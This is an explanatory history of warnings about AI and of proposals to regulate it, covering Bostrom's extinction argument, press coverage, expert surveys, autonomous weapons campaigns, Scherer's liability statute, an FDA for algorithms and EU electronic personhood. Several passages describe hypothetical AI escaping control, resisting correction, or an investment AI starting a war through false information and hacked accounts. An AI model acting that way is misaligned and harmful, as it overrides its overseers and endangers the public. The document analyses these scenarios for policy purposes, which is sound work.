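Hanson's objection is the most damaging because the extinction argument depends on one machine escaping everyone's control. If many systems improve together, people and other machines have a chance to catch one that misbehaves. But the systems could still have badly chosen goals, since a hundred companies could make that mistake as easily as one. Brundage thought the book showed that the subject deserved research but said little about what anyone should do.

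### How the warnings became robot stories

Musk recommended the book on Twitter on August 2, 2014, adding that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". On October 24, an audience member at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) asked him about AI. According to Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014), he guessed that it was humanity's biggest existential threat, compared developing it to "summoning the demon", and said it would make HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, look like a puppy. He also said he was "increasingly inclined to think" there should be some regulatory oversight, perhaps national and international. He made a more specific call for regulation in 2017.

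The Register (2014) printed Musk's sentence as "Increasingly scientists think there should be some regulatory oversight", which presented one businessman's inclination as a trend among researchers. Other outlets changed the threat he had described. Digital Trends' *Elon Musk warns MIT students against 'summoning the demon' of AI* reported that he wanted oversight to stop machines from enslaving humanity. International Business Times' *Forget Islamist Militants Or Ebola* described his fear as one of "machines that can think for themselves". Musk had not been careful either, telling the business channel CNBC in June that there had been movies about this, "like Terminator".

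Other warnings got similar headlines. The blogger Eugene Wei reposted an earlier version of the Hawking article under the title "We should take Skynet seriously". TechRadar referred to Siri, Apple's phone assistant, instead of Skynet in its headline "Stephen Hawking warns of a future where Siri is in control". Slate ran an extract from Bostrom's book, on how intelligence relates to goals, under the headline "You Should Be Terrified of Superintelligent Machines".

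In January 2015 a Reddit user asked Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates how much of an existential threat machine superintelligence would be. Gates answered that he was "in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence". He said machines would first do a lot of jobs without being superintelligent, which should be good if people managed it well, and that a few decades later they would be intelligent enough to worry about. The New Daily's *Gates warns of robot rise* (2015) reported that he was concerned about "super robots". The BBC's *Microsoft's Bill Gates insists AI is a threat* also quoted Eric Horvitz, who ran a Microsoft research laboratory and had chaired the AAAI panel in 2009. Horvitz said "I fundamentally don't think that's going to happen" about the prospect of people losing control of some kinds of intelligence.

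Steve Wozniak, who co-founded Apple, added his own warning that March. Quartz's *Steve Wozniak says world domination by robots could be thwarted* quotes him calling the future "scary and very bad for people" and wondering whether humans would end up as gods, family pets or ants that get stepped on. Independent Institute's *Apple Co-Founder Steve Wozniak on Humans Becoming Gods, Pets, or Ants* reports that he foresaw computers that mimic human consciousness. He soon became more optimistic. International Business Times UK's *Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak* reports his view that smarter robots would realise they needed people, and that being the family pet would be pleasant. He gave little argument for either opinion, so although his fame made them news, they are poor evidence about AI.

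In September 2014, an interviewer asked Bostrom whether his scenario would be like *Terminator*. In *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence* (2014), he said that novels and films have a "good-story bias" and need human heroes, growing difficulties and a machine with a fatal flaw. A scenario in which nothing unusual happens until everybody is suddenly dead makes a bad film, but he thought it far more likely than men with machine guns fighting a robot army. He also said that his concern had nothing in particular to do with robots.

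Russell was blunter in a contribution to the website Edge that November, writing that the primary concern was the ability to make high-quality decisions, not "spooky emergent consciousness". When a system's objective depends on only some of the variables it controls, he explained, it will often push the rest to extreme values, because nothing in the objective limits them. A program that plans a factory's output, with no term in its objective for the river outside, will poison the river if that saves a little money. The better it is at planning, the more thoroughly it will do so. The mechanism works in a simple program as well as in a superintelligence, so it connects the distant danger with faults that engineers meet every day.

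### The letter of January 2015

Tegmark's Future of Life Institute tried to bring the two kinds of worry together. It held a private conference in Puerto Rico at the start of 2015 and then published an open letter calling for research on making AI "robust and beneficial". CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), from the Cambridge centre, lists Hawking, Musk, Bostrom and Yudkowsky among the first signatories, along with Horvitz, all three founders of DeepMind (the AI company Google had bought) and the president of AAAI. More than 11,000 people eventually signed.

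The Future of Life Institute's letter had to be mild for both Bostrom and Horvitz to sign it. It mentions great potential benefits and avoiding "potential pitfalls", but contains no call for regulation or a pause. Russell, Tegmark and Daniel Dewey wrote the longer agenda that accompanied it under the same name, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016). It covers lost jobs, liability, privacy and autonomous weapons, as well as loss of control to a superintelligence.

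Russell, Dewey and Tegmark half-joked in their agenda that if driverless cars halved the roughly 40,000 yearly deaths on American roads, their makers might get 20,000 lawsuits and no thank-you notes. They also asked whether existing law on software and the internet could deal with AI or whether AI needed separate treatment. Legal scholars took up that question over the next two years. When Reddit users asked Gates about regulating AI in March 2016, he said he had not seen a concrete proposal for how to do it (Hutt, 2016, *Bill Gates on Reddit*).

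The technical part of the agenda separates four things that can go wrong. Engineers may fail to build the system they specified (verification), or may specify the wrong system (validity). An attacker may tamper with it (security). People may also be unable to correct a running system that turns out to be wrong (control). A company that sells software for screening job applicants could use the whole list. Losing control is as frightening as it is in Bostrom's book only if the machine has a reason to resist correction.

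### Thirty years of The New York Times

Horvitz himself helped measure how much of this fear reached ordinary readers. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2017) collected every article that The New York Times published between January 1986 and May 2016, more than three million in all. They kept the paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", a little over 8,000. Three workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, rated each paragraph, at 15 cents a time, for its relevance to AI and its optimism about it. They also ticked which hopes and fears from a list the paragraph expressed.

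Fast and Horvitz had to decide how many of the three workers must mark a fear in a paragraph before it counted. They checked this only on military uses. Requiring two workers produced no false alarms but missed 41% of the real cases. Requiring one missed none of the cases they knew of, but about a fifth of the paragraphs they counted were mistakes. They chose one because some fears were rare, such as loss of control, which came up only 231 times in thirty years.

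Coverage of AI rose sharply from late 2009, after deep learning had begun to show results and a front-page article had covered Horvitz's panel. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one throughout. The share of AI articles that mentioned loss of control had more than tripled since the 1980s. Worry about jobs and about machines without ethics also rose sharply in the last years of the period. As a check, Fast and Horvitz trained a program on the labelled paragraphs and ran it on Reddit comments from 2010 to 2015, where worry about loss of control rose in the same way.

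The finding supports only part of the usual account. Fear of uncontrollable machines did grow, but from a very low level, in a newspaper that was mostly optimistic about AI, and fear for jobs grew too. The study also can't show how many articles were about self-aware machines. Its "loss of control" category, for which Fast and Horvitz gave "Skynet or 'Ex Machina' scenarios" as examples, would have included both a paragraph about a conscious robot and one about Russell's optimiser. The New York Times was also more sober than the papers that ran pictures of the Terminator.

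### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, who had sat on the 2009 panel, was now chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. In March 2015 he said that worrying about a rise of killer robots was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars, which might be a problem one day, though nobody had set foot there yet. He thought job losses deserved the attention instead.

The comparison works if the problem will arrive slowly and leave time to deal with it. A colony on Mars would fill up visibly, over generations. Bostrom expected a sudden change and only one attempt, so using the comparison against him assumes the point in dispute. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell changed the example, comparing AI research to a plan to move the whole human race to Mars with no thought for what people would breathe there.

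Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle and had signed the 2015 letter, set out to show that most experts agreed with Ng. Bostrom had reported surveys that asked four groups when they expected "human-level machine intelligence", defined as one that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median answers were a 10% chance by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. Only 170 of the 549 people Bostrom and his colleague Vincent Müller approached had replied. About two-thirds of the respondents came from two conferences, one on the philosophy of AI and one on general AI, whose participants were already interested in the subject. Bostrom warned that the samples were small and perhaps unrepresentative, and thought the answers put too little probability on late dates.

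In 2016 Etzioni quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence to 193 fellows of AAAI, the society's most distinguished members, and asked when they thought "we will achieve" it. Eighty replied. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% more than 25 years and 25% never. Etzioni added the last two groups together and described superintelligence as beyond the foreseeable horizon for 92.5% of the experts. He published the result in *MIT Technology Review* under a headline saying that experts did not think superintelligence was a threat to humanity.

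Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Russell replied in the same magazine that November. Etzioni had asked about dates, so his survey could not show whether anyone was worried. The answer "more than 25 years" also fits Bostrom's figures fairly well, since his middle estimate for human-level AI was 2040, with superintelligence later. Dafoe and Russell pointed out that Bostrom's surveys had asked about consequences. Among the most-cited researchers who answered, more than half gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity.

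Etzioni was right that the fellows he surveyed were a better cross-section of established AI researchers. Only 29 of the most-cited researchers had answered Bostrom and Müller, so "more than half" of them means about 15 people. But Dafoe and Russell were right that Etzioni asked the wrong question. Together, the two surveys show that few leading researchers in the middle of the decade expected superintelligence soon, but they provide very little evidence of how many thought it dangerous.

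Later surveys are much bigger, though their results still depend on the wording of the questions. In 2023 Katja Grace, who had criticised Bostrom's account of speed, and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The middle estimate was a 50% chance by 2047 that unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, the typical respondent said 5%. Others were asked about the same outcome caused specifically by people's inability to control AI, and the typical answer was 10%. The second question covers only some of the cases in the first, so its probability cannot be higher. Neither number is therefore a careful forecast, but both are well above zero. Many prominent researchers, including Bengio, signed a statement on the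 risk of extinction that year.

By 2025 experts disagreed more about what kind of thing AI is than about dates. Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI professionals and found two camps, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and another that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. About 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", Bostrom's name for the third step of his argument. In a survey that AAAI published the same year, 76% of 475 respondents thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce general AI. That forecast concerns only one method, and models have improved a great deal since. Expert opinion on loss of control was still divided in 2026.

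### Killer robots

A different campaign was already using Ng's phrase "killer robots." In November 2012 Human Rights Watch and a human rights clinic at Harvard Law School published *Losing Humanity: The Case against Killer Robots*. It called for a preemptive ban on weapons that could select and attack targets without human intervention. The report argued that such weapons could not reliably tell civilians from soldiers, or judge whether an attack would harm too many civilians for the military gain. It also argued that nobody could fairly be held responsible for their crimes, and that without feelings they would have no compassion to stop them from shooting. The danger here comes from the machine's lack of awareness, unlike in the Terminator films, where the trouble begins when a machine becomes self-aware.

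A coalition of non-profits launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London in April 2013. The memorable name helped with the press but also invited pictures of metal skeletons, while the campaigners feared much simpler technology. In July 2015 thousands of AI and robotics researchers, with Hawking, Musk and Wozniak, signed another Future of Life Institute letter. Its example was an armed quadcopter that could search for and kill people who met certain criteria. The signatories thought such weapons were feasible within years and would become cheap and common, "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", because they needed no rare materials. They wanted a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control.

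The Terminator image did the campaign some harm, because a government could reply that it had no plans to build one. Governments began discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva in May 2014, under a UN treaty on conventional arms, and a formal group of experts has met since 2017. The group works by consensus, so a few military powers can hold up any agreement. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked for a binding treaty by 2026, and in December 2024 the General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further talks. The expert group was to draft the elements of an agreement in time for the arms treaty's review conference in November 2026, but its task left open whether the agreement would be binding.

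## 2014 to 2017: proposals to regulate AI as a whole

At least two concrete proposals for regulating AI were already public in March 2016, when Bill Gates told Reddit users that he had not seen one. Ryan Calo had proposed a federal robotics commission in September 2014. In May 2015 Matthew Scherer, an American lawyer in private practice, posted a draft of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Scherer, 2015), which outlined a statute, an agency and a rule for deciding who pays after an accident. By the end of July 2017 a Justice Department lawyer had suggested treating some software like new medicines, the European Parliament had raised the idea of making robots legal persons, and Elon Musk had asked the governors of the American states to act before it was too late. None of these proposals became law, though people continue to propose parts of them.

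### A commission that gives advice

*The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission* (Calo, 2014) begins with drivers' complaints that their Toyotas sped up by themselves. The American road-safety regulator found that floor mats could trap the accelerator pedal, but it could not tell whether the software was also at fault. It asked NASA, which builds partly autonomous machines for exploring other planets, and NASA cleared the software in February 2011. Calo did not think the government could keep relying on NASA for such expertise.

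Officials without such help had already made mistakes. In 2011 Nevada passed the first American law on driverless cars, but it defined an autonomous vehicle so broadly that it included ordinary cars with crash-avoidance systems. The state had to repeal and rewrite the definition. According to Calo, the aviation regulator said no to Amazon's plan to deliver parcels by drone because it did not know how to respond.

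Calo thought robots needed their own body of expertise because they can injure people, which ordinary software rarely does, and because people respond to them as if they were human. Soldiers have reportedly risked their lives to save a military robot. Robots also do useful things that nobody planned, which creates a problem for criminal and accident law, since both depend on what a person intended or could have foreseen. For example, the artist Darius Kazemi wrote a program that buys random things on Amazon. If it bought something illegal, many statutes would not apply to Kazemi, because he never intended the purchase.

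The commission would start with a handful of engineers and lawyers. It would fund basic research, advise other agencies and lawmakers, bring companies and academics together, and file briefs in court cases centered on complicated software. It would make no rules, and Calo thought a body with the power to enforce rules on anything to do with robots would be "deeply inadvisable" so early.

The libertarian magazine Reason doubted that such good intentions would last, and its article *Do We Really Need a Federal Robotics Commission?* pointed to what had happened to earlier agencies. Calo gave this suspicion some support, because he also called the commission the kernel of an agency that could one day regulate in earnest. Robohub's *When it comes to regulating robotics, multiple questions are at issue* (2014) complained that he had left out several existing bodies, among them the National Robotics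 Initiative and two groups in Congress. Congress never created the commission. Some of the work later went to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which Calo had considered for the job and rejected.

### Why Scherer thought AI was hard to regulate

The finished version of Scherer's draft, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016), appeared in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology. Scherer thanked Daniel Dewey, who had helped write the 2015 research agenda, and Luke Muehlhauser of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute for their comments, so people who worried about superintelligence contributed to the fullest legal proposal of the decade. But the paper started from an ordinary idea in accident law, "public risk", Peter Huber's term for dangers that come from mass production, reach many people, and lie largely outside the understanding and control of those who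 bear them. Scherer asked why AI would be a harder case than nuclear power or mass-produced goods.

One difficulty in regulating AI as a whole is that people disagree on what it is. The standard textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, lists eight definitions. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", said there was no solid definition of intelligence that did not refer to human intelligence. What people count as intelligence also changes. They once considered chess a mark of intelligence, but decided it did not require intelligence once computers learned to play it.

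Scherer considered the usual definitions of AI and found that none would work in a statute. Defining AI as a machine that pursues goals replaces one vague word with another. If a goal implies an intention, a court would have to decide whether machines can have intentions. If a goal is any purpose that someone can state, even a stamping machine would count as AI. Defining AI as a machine that acts rationally would cover harmless chess programs and leave out irrational programs, which might be more dangerous because they are harder to predict. Scherer settled on defining AI as any machine that can do tasks that would require intelligence if a person did them, and admitted that this was circular. That is good enough for an article, but a company that would face heavier liability if its junk-mail filter counted as AI would want a better definition.

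Another problem is that AI does things its makers did not foresee. C-Path, a program that learned to assess breast cancer from images of tissue, found that the supporting tissue around a tumour predicted a patient's survival better than the cancer cells did, which went against medical opinion. Scherer attributed this to computing power rather than creativity. A person with limited time looks for an adequate solution, while a computer can search far more possibilities and is not limited by habit. Designers want unexpected solutions, because a program that finds only what they expected is less useful to them.

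Under American law, an event between a careless act and an injury can relieve the careless person of liability if it is sufficiently independent. Lawyers call such an event a superseding cause. An AI system that keeps learning after its sale behaves partly according to what it has encountered since then. If it caused an accident, its makers could argue that this experience, which they could neither control nor predict, was a superseding cause of the harm. If courts agreed, the victim might have nobody to sue.

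The makers may also lose control. Scherer separated a loss of local control, in which the people legally responsible for a system can no longer direct it, from a loss of general control, in which nobody can. If a thief hijacks a delivery drone, its owner loses local control, but the loss is not general because the thief can still land it. A breakdown, a break-in, a computer's speed or a programming mistake could cause either kind. Scherer did not think a general loss would always be dangerous, since the system's objectives might happen to suit the public, but he thought this would be hard to ensure. His example, from Russell and Norvig, is a machine told to minimise human suffering, which would do best by killing everyone because people suffer even in good conditions.

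In his footnotes, Scherer defined an "autonomous" machine as one that acts without direct human instruction, and wrote that the word does not imply "the metaphysical qualities of consciousness or self-awareness". He made the same denial for "learning", which means using new data to change how a system acts, and for "experience", which means the data the system gathers. The article is therefore not an example of lawyers worrying about self-aware machines.

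### Train stations and data centres

Regulators have usually known where to find a dangerous industry, because a nuclear plant or a chemical works needs a site, equipment and workers who turn up every day. Scherer gave four reasons why AI research might be different. It could be done with little visible infrastructure, by people in many places, using components developed separately, and outsiders might not be able to see how the resulting system works.

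AI research can be discreet, needing little visible equipment. McGinnis had written that institutions no richer than colleges were doing it. Scherer thought even this overstated the resources needed, because anyone with a fairly modern computer and an internet connection could contribute from a garage, a dorm room or the lobby of a train station. Research can also be diffuse, with contributors who live far apart and belong to no common organisation. By April 2015, volunteers had made more than 18,000 changes to scikit-learn, a free library of machine-learning code. On one day that month, nine people made nineteen changes, and those who gave a location were in Switzerland, France, the United States and India. Research can be discrete, because people build the parts of a system separately, at different times, without knowing what others will make from them. It can also be opaque. Mechanics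 everywhere know how a car's 30,000 or so parts work together, but the code inside a bought-in software component is often secret.

A country that tried to regulate AI development directly might find no one to inspect, and firms could move the work abroad. After an accident, a victim would face many possible defendants, some of whom had written their part of the system years earlier for another purpose.

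But Scherer doubted that the most powerful systems would be built this way. He noted that Google had spent $500 million on DeepMind in January 2014 and that every other large technology company was investing too. If computing power turned out to be crucial, he expected that only governments and big corporations would be able to build strong AI for many years. According to the figures he collected, the human brain had about thirty times the computing power of the fastest supercomputer of 2015 and about twenty million times that of a laptop.

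In 2026 this looks like the article's best forecast. Companies train the most capable models in data centres that cost billions of dollars and can use as much electricity as several hundred thousand homes. These sites need land, permits, grid connections and specialised chips from a few suppliers, so a regulator can find out who is building them and where. Frontier research is no longer discreet, and a few companies do most of it.

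The other features describe today's AI better. When a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers set during training, anyone can copy the model and alter it in private, and developers all over the world combine models with other people's software. Models have also become more opaque as they have grown. Training may become less visible, because better methods keep reducing the computing needed for a given ability, and a system that needs a giant data centre today may need a much smaller one in a few years. A rule on training frontier models is therefore easier to enforce than Scherer feared in 2016, but a rule on what people do with the models afterwards is about as hard to enforce as he feared.

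### The Artificial Intelligence Development Act

Scherer divided the work of regulating AI among institutions according to what each does well. Legislators can claim to speak for the public but know little about the technology. An agency can hire specialists and act before anything goes wrong. Courts are good at establishing what happened in one accident but poor at judging a whole technology, because they see only its failures and hear from experts the lawyers pick.

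He called his proposed statute the Artificial Intelligence Development Act. It would aim to make AI safe, secure, open to human control and in line with human interests. An independent agency would carry it out, under a board appointed by the executive and approved by the legislature. The board would define AI, review the definition periodically and submit it to the legislature for approval, because the definition would determine the scope of the agency's power.

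Developers would first test their systems under the agency's rules, and those tests would be exempt from the Act's heavier liability. In return, developers would have to run the tests in a closed environment. The board might forbid testing on networked computers, on robots or other machines that can move physical objects, or on systems above a certain level of computing power. The limit on computing power is an early version of the thresholds in later AI laws.

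A developer that wanted a certificate would hand over the complete source code, a description of the hardware and software used in testing, the results, and anything else relevant to safety. Agency staff would then run their own tests and judge the risk of physical harm, how well the system's goals matched people's, and whether people could keep control of it. They could limit a certificate to certain settings, and approve new versions of a certified system by a shorter route, as the drug regulator does with generic medicines. A developer that let retailers modify its system would lose the benefit of the certificate. Programs already on the market for a year before the Act would mostly be exempt.

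Certification would be voluntary and, unlike a drug regulator, the agency Scherer proposed could not ban uncertified systems. Liability rules would instead encourage companies to apply. A person hurt by a certified system would have to prove that somebody had been negligent, but everyone who developed, sold or operated an uncertified system would be strictly liable. Their liability would be "joint and several", so the victim could collect the full amount from any one of them and leave that firm to recover the others' shares.

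The agency would also run a compensation fund, paid for by fees or by Congress. The fund would cover only certified systems, and only when all the private firms involved were insolvent. After any successful negligence suit over the design of a certified system, the agency would have to publish a report, like those that follow air crashes. Courts would try the cases, and if the parties disagreed about whether a system was still the certified version, a judge would first settle that and find the point at which it had changed. Firms before that point would keep their protection, and those after it would be strictly liable.

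### A $3 million injury

Suppose one firm designed a delivery robot's software, another built the robot and a third operates it. If the robot knocks down a pedestrian, causing $3 million in losses, the pedestrian's compensation under Scherer's Act would depend on whether the AI was certified and which firms could still pay.

| Certified? | The firms | What the pedestrian must prove | What the pedestrian receives |
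|---|---|---|---|
| No | All solvent | That the robot caused the injury | $3 million, from any one firm |
| No | Designer bankrupt | That the robot caused the injury | $3 million, from the builder or the operator |
| No | All bankrupt | That the robot caused the injury | Whatever the firms have left |
| Yes | All solvent, none careless | Negligence, which did not happen | Nothing |
| Yes | Only the designer careless, and bankrupt | The designer's negligence | Whatever the designer has left |
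| Yes | Designer careless, all bankrupt | The designer's negligence | $3 million, with the fund covering the shortfall |

In the first case, the pedestrian might collect the full $3 million from the operator. If a court then assigned 50% of the responsibility to the designer, 30% to the builder and 20% to the operator, the operator would recover $1.5 million from the designer and $900,000 from the builder, leaving it to pay $600,000. If the designer were bankrupt, the other two would have to cover its $1.5 million. If they split it in the same proportions, the builder would pay $1.8 million in total and the operator $1.2 million. An operator would therefore have good reason to examine a designer's finances and software closely before buying an uncertified robot.

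In the fourth case, which involves a certified system, the victim would receive nothing. In the fifth, also certified, a pedestrian who had won in court could collect almost nothing, because the fund would pay only if the builder and the operator were also insolvent. Firms would have an incentive to seek certification because it would reduce what they owe. If a fleet of robots caused ten such injuries a year, and victims could prove carelessness in two, the firms would owe $30 million without a certificate and $6 million with one. The other eight victims would bear the $24 million difference. Scherer could have avoided this by letting the fund pay whenever a certified system hurt someone and no firm was at fault.

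The philosopher and legal scholar John Danaher discussed the draft on the website of IEET, a small think tank on emerging technology. He thought the proposal was clever but overlooked difficulties that Scherer himself had listed. If AI systems do things that nobody can foresee, an agency's staff cannot easily certify one as safe. If the developers are scattered amateurs with no product to sell, the threat of a lawsuit may not deter them. Danaher also thought the scheme would offer little to anyone who believed AI posed an existential threat.

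The point about certification is serious, but it also applies to medicines, which regulators approve without being able to foresee every side effect. The point about amateurs has lost force at the frontier, for the reasons Scherer gave. Liability is a weak defence against the worst cases, because a company cannot lose more than it owns. A possible loss of a trillion dollars deters it no more than one that would bankrupt it. The exemption for testing makes this worse, because a developer could lose control of a powerful system before offering it for sale, when only the rules on closed environments would protect the public. Scherer conceded at the end that a catastrophic risk might call for something as strict as drug approval.

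Legislators did not take up the Act. Scherer's later work on workers' rights and employers' use of AI was part of the decade's general shift in focus toward particular uses of AI.

### An FDA for algorithms

In *An FDA for Algorithms*, Tutt (2017) proposed that companies should need approval before selling certain complex and dangerous algorithms. The proposal was modeled on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve new medicines. Andrew Tutt worked at the Justice Department but wrote in a personal capacity. Tutt preferred the word "algorithm" to "robot" because the danger comes from software that learns, whether or not it has a body.

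The agency would leave most software alone. Tutt sketched a scale from type 0, a fixed set of instructions, to type 4, an algorithm that can improve itself. Type 2 is a "black box" whose behaviour is difficult or impossible to predict or explain. Type 3 is nicknamed "Sentient", but Tutt defined it only by performance, as an algorithm that can pass a Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in a typed conversation. Chatbots have since passed versions of that test, but passing does not show whether they feel anything. Tutt thought type 4 was probably a long way off.

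His main argument was historical. In 1937 an American company sold a medicine dissolved in a sweet-tasting liquid that it had not tested for toxicity. The liquid poisoned and killed more than a hundred people, many of them children. The following year, Congress gave the FDA power to review drugs before sale. It tightened the rules again after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects around the world. Tutt thought algorithms would also cause a disaster before they were regulated unless Congress acted first. The history may also be a reason to doubt that Congress would, since it waited for a disaster both times.

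Approval would need a measurable standard, and one of Tutt's examples shows how demanding that could be. A self-driving car would have to be involved in fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, the American rate in 2012, with 95% statistical confidence. Suppose that a test fleet has no fatal accidents at all. If the true rate were 1.13, the chance of such a clean record over *n* miles would be about

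e^(−1.13 × *n* / 100,000,000)

This falls below 5% only when *n* reaches about 265 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve years to cover that distance, and a major software change might mean starting again. A real agency would have to accept simulations, or let cars onto the road in stages and watch what happened.

Under another of Tutt's standards, software that screens job applicants must not under-represent any legally protected group by more than 20%, an old benchmark in American employment law. The same proposal thus covered both self-improving machines and discrimination by software.

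Tutt rejected leaving cars to the road regulator and drones to the aviation regulator, because the same algorithm might one day drive a car and fly a plane. *Regulating Black-Box Medicine* (2017) took the opposite approach and asked how the existing FDA should handle algorithms in medicine. It proposed that developers disclose the information behind their software, so that hospitals and insurers could help to evaluate it in use. The FDA has since authorised more than a thousand medical devices that use AI, but Congress has not created a general agency for algorithms. The idea of such an agency revived in the 2020s. AI Now Institute's *Why an Independent Agency and Why the FDA* took Tutt's proposal seriously but warned that approval could become box-ticking and that the industry might capture its regulator.

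### Electronic persons

In Europe, Mady Delvaux, a Luxembourg member of the European Parliament, drafted a report for its legal affairs committee in May 2016. *Recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (Delvaux, 2016) warned that AI could surpass human intellect within a few decades and, if people did not prepare, threaten their ability "to ensure the survival of the species". It also said that Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics applied to the people who design and use robots "until such time, if ever, that robots become or are made self-aware".

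Neither phrase survived in the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), adopted on February 16, 2017. The text still opens with Frankenstein's monster and the Golem of Prague, but it says only that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity in the long term. Its sentence on Asimov no longer mentions self-awareness. The Parliament also dropped Delvaux's suggestion that member states seriously consider a basic income. It kept her concern with jobs and added a passage on non-discrimination and transparency in machine learning. These changes, made over nine months, were much like those in the wider debate.

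The resolution asked the European Commission, which drafts the union's laws, to define a "smart robot". It suggested that such a robot would gain autonomy through sensors or by exchanging data, have some physical form, adapt its behaviour to its surroundings and not be biologically alive, with the ability to learn as an optional feature. It also asked the Commission to consider a register of advanced robots and a European agency for robotics and AI. Like Calo's commission, the agency would mainly supply expertise.

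The Parliament left open whether accidents should fall under strict liability or a "risk management" approach, which puts the burden on whoever is best able to reduce the danger. It suggested compulsory insurance, as for cars, with a fund for uninsured damage. Manufacturers, owners or users who paid into a fund might get limited liability. The last option on the list, which became famous, was to give the most sophisticated robots the long-run status of "electronic persons", responsible for making good the damage they cause.

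In law, a person is anything that can own property, sue and be sued, so an "electronic person" need not be conscious, just as a company is not. Scherer had mentioned a similar scheme in his conclusion, under which an AI system would own assets and victims would sue the system instead of its owner. The danger is that the owner could use the system to avoid liability. If the delivery robot were an electronic person with $1 million in its fund, the pedestrian might get $1 million of the $3 million, and the firms that built and ran the robot would owe nothing more. Scherer saw this danger and proposed that courts should be able to hold owners liable when a system has too little money.

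In April 2018 more than 150 experts in AI, robotics, law and ethics published an open letter to the Commission against giving robots legal personality. They said the idea overestimated what robots could do and rested on a picture distorted by science fiction and sensational news. They argued that a robot with the status of a human being would acquire rights to dignity and pay. They also argued that a company's legal personality depends on the people who direct it, and that a trust needs a human manager. The arguments about companies and trusts are strong, since a robot with people behind it needs no personality of its own. The human rights argument is weaker, because the proposal was about money and stated that for the present the responsibility "must lie with a human and not a robot".

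The resolution did not bind the Commission, though Dentons, an international law firm, pointed out that the Commission would have to justify a refusal. The Commission left electronic persons out of its AI strategy in April 2018, its expert group on liability advised against them in 2019, and the Parliament itself gave up the idea in 2020. In 2022 the Commission proposed a directive to make it easier to prove fault in cases involving AI, then abandoned it in 2025. A revised law on defective products, which covers software, remains, and member states had to put it into effect by December 2026.

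### Musk and the governors

On July 15, 2017, Musk spoke to the National Governors Association in Rhode Island and called AI a fundamental risk to the existence of civilisation. He said regulators usually act after many bad things have happened and the public has complained for years, which would be too late with AI. He wanted an agency that would learn what companies were doing before writing rules. He thought people were not reacting because the danger would seem unreal until they saw "robots going down the street killing people".

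The robots got into the headlines, but the example Musk worked out for the governors did not involve any. He imagined an AI with the goal of increasing the value of a share portfolio. It might buy shares in arms manufacturers and then start a war by using false information and hacked accounts. Like Omohundro's chess robot, this AI would not need to be self-aware to do harm in pursuit of its goal.

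Doug Ducey, the governor of Arizona, replied that he was surprised to hear a call for regulation before anyone knew what they were dealing with. Arizona had attracted companies testing self-driving cars by regulating them lightly, and the fatal crash in Tempe happened eight months after his reply. The crash supports Musk's complaint that rules come after deaths, though a decent road-safety rule would have dealt with it and an agency for superintelligence might not have. The governors had no power to create a national agency, and Congress did not try to create one.

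Oren Etzioni, who had already questioned whether experts feared superintelligence, was the most persistent critic of general regulation. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated?* (2017), he and his father, the sociologist Amitai Etzioni, argued that AI is a technique used in many products, so a law on AI as such would have no sensible boundary. They also argued that other countries would keep developing AI, and that delay would lead to deaths that safer cars and better diagnoses could prevent. They preferred to regulate applications.

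Scherer had already raised the problem of defining AI's boundaries, and thought an agency could work with an imperfect definition, as other regulators do. The more important disagreement is about where the danger arises, since the authorities for cars or hospitals have no power over a system that is still in its developer's laboratory.

That September, Etzioni answered Musk in The New York Times with three rules. An AI system should obey all the laws that apply to its human operator, so that nobody can excuse a crime by saying that their AI did it. It should disclose that it is not human, and it should not keep or pass on confidential information without permission. The rules are modest, but they apply to every use of AI, so even the leading opponent of regulating AI as a whole proposed some general principles. Governments mostly followed the Etzionis' advice to regulate applications. Calo's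 roadmap of the same year dealt largely with fairness, force, safety, privacy and work, and the European Union's proposal of 2021 sorted AI mainly by use.

### Strict liability returns

Strict liability for AI returned in July 2026 in a model bill for American states from the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the open letters of 2015. The institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* would declare the development of the most powerful models an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting. As under Scherer's Act, liability would be joint and several, and a victim would not have to prove carelessness. A summary from the institute, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), explains that it takes this approach because the relevant choices are hidden inside a few companies' laboratories, a problem Scherer called opacity.

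The bill is much narrower than Scherer's. It covers only catastrophes, meaning at least 100 deaths, serious injury to at least 500 people, major disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion in property damage, over a period of up to twelve months. It would not cover the pedestrian with the $3 million injury. If one company's models injured 500 people that badly within a year, the company would owe them $1.5 billion, but ordinary law would apply if there were only 499 victims and the harm met none of the other criteria.

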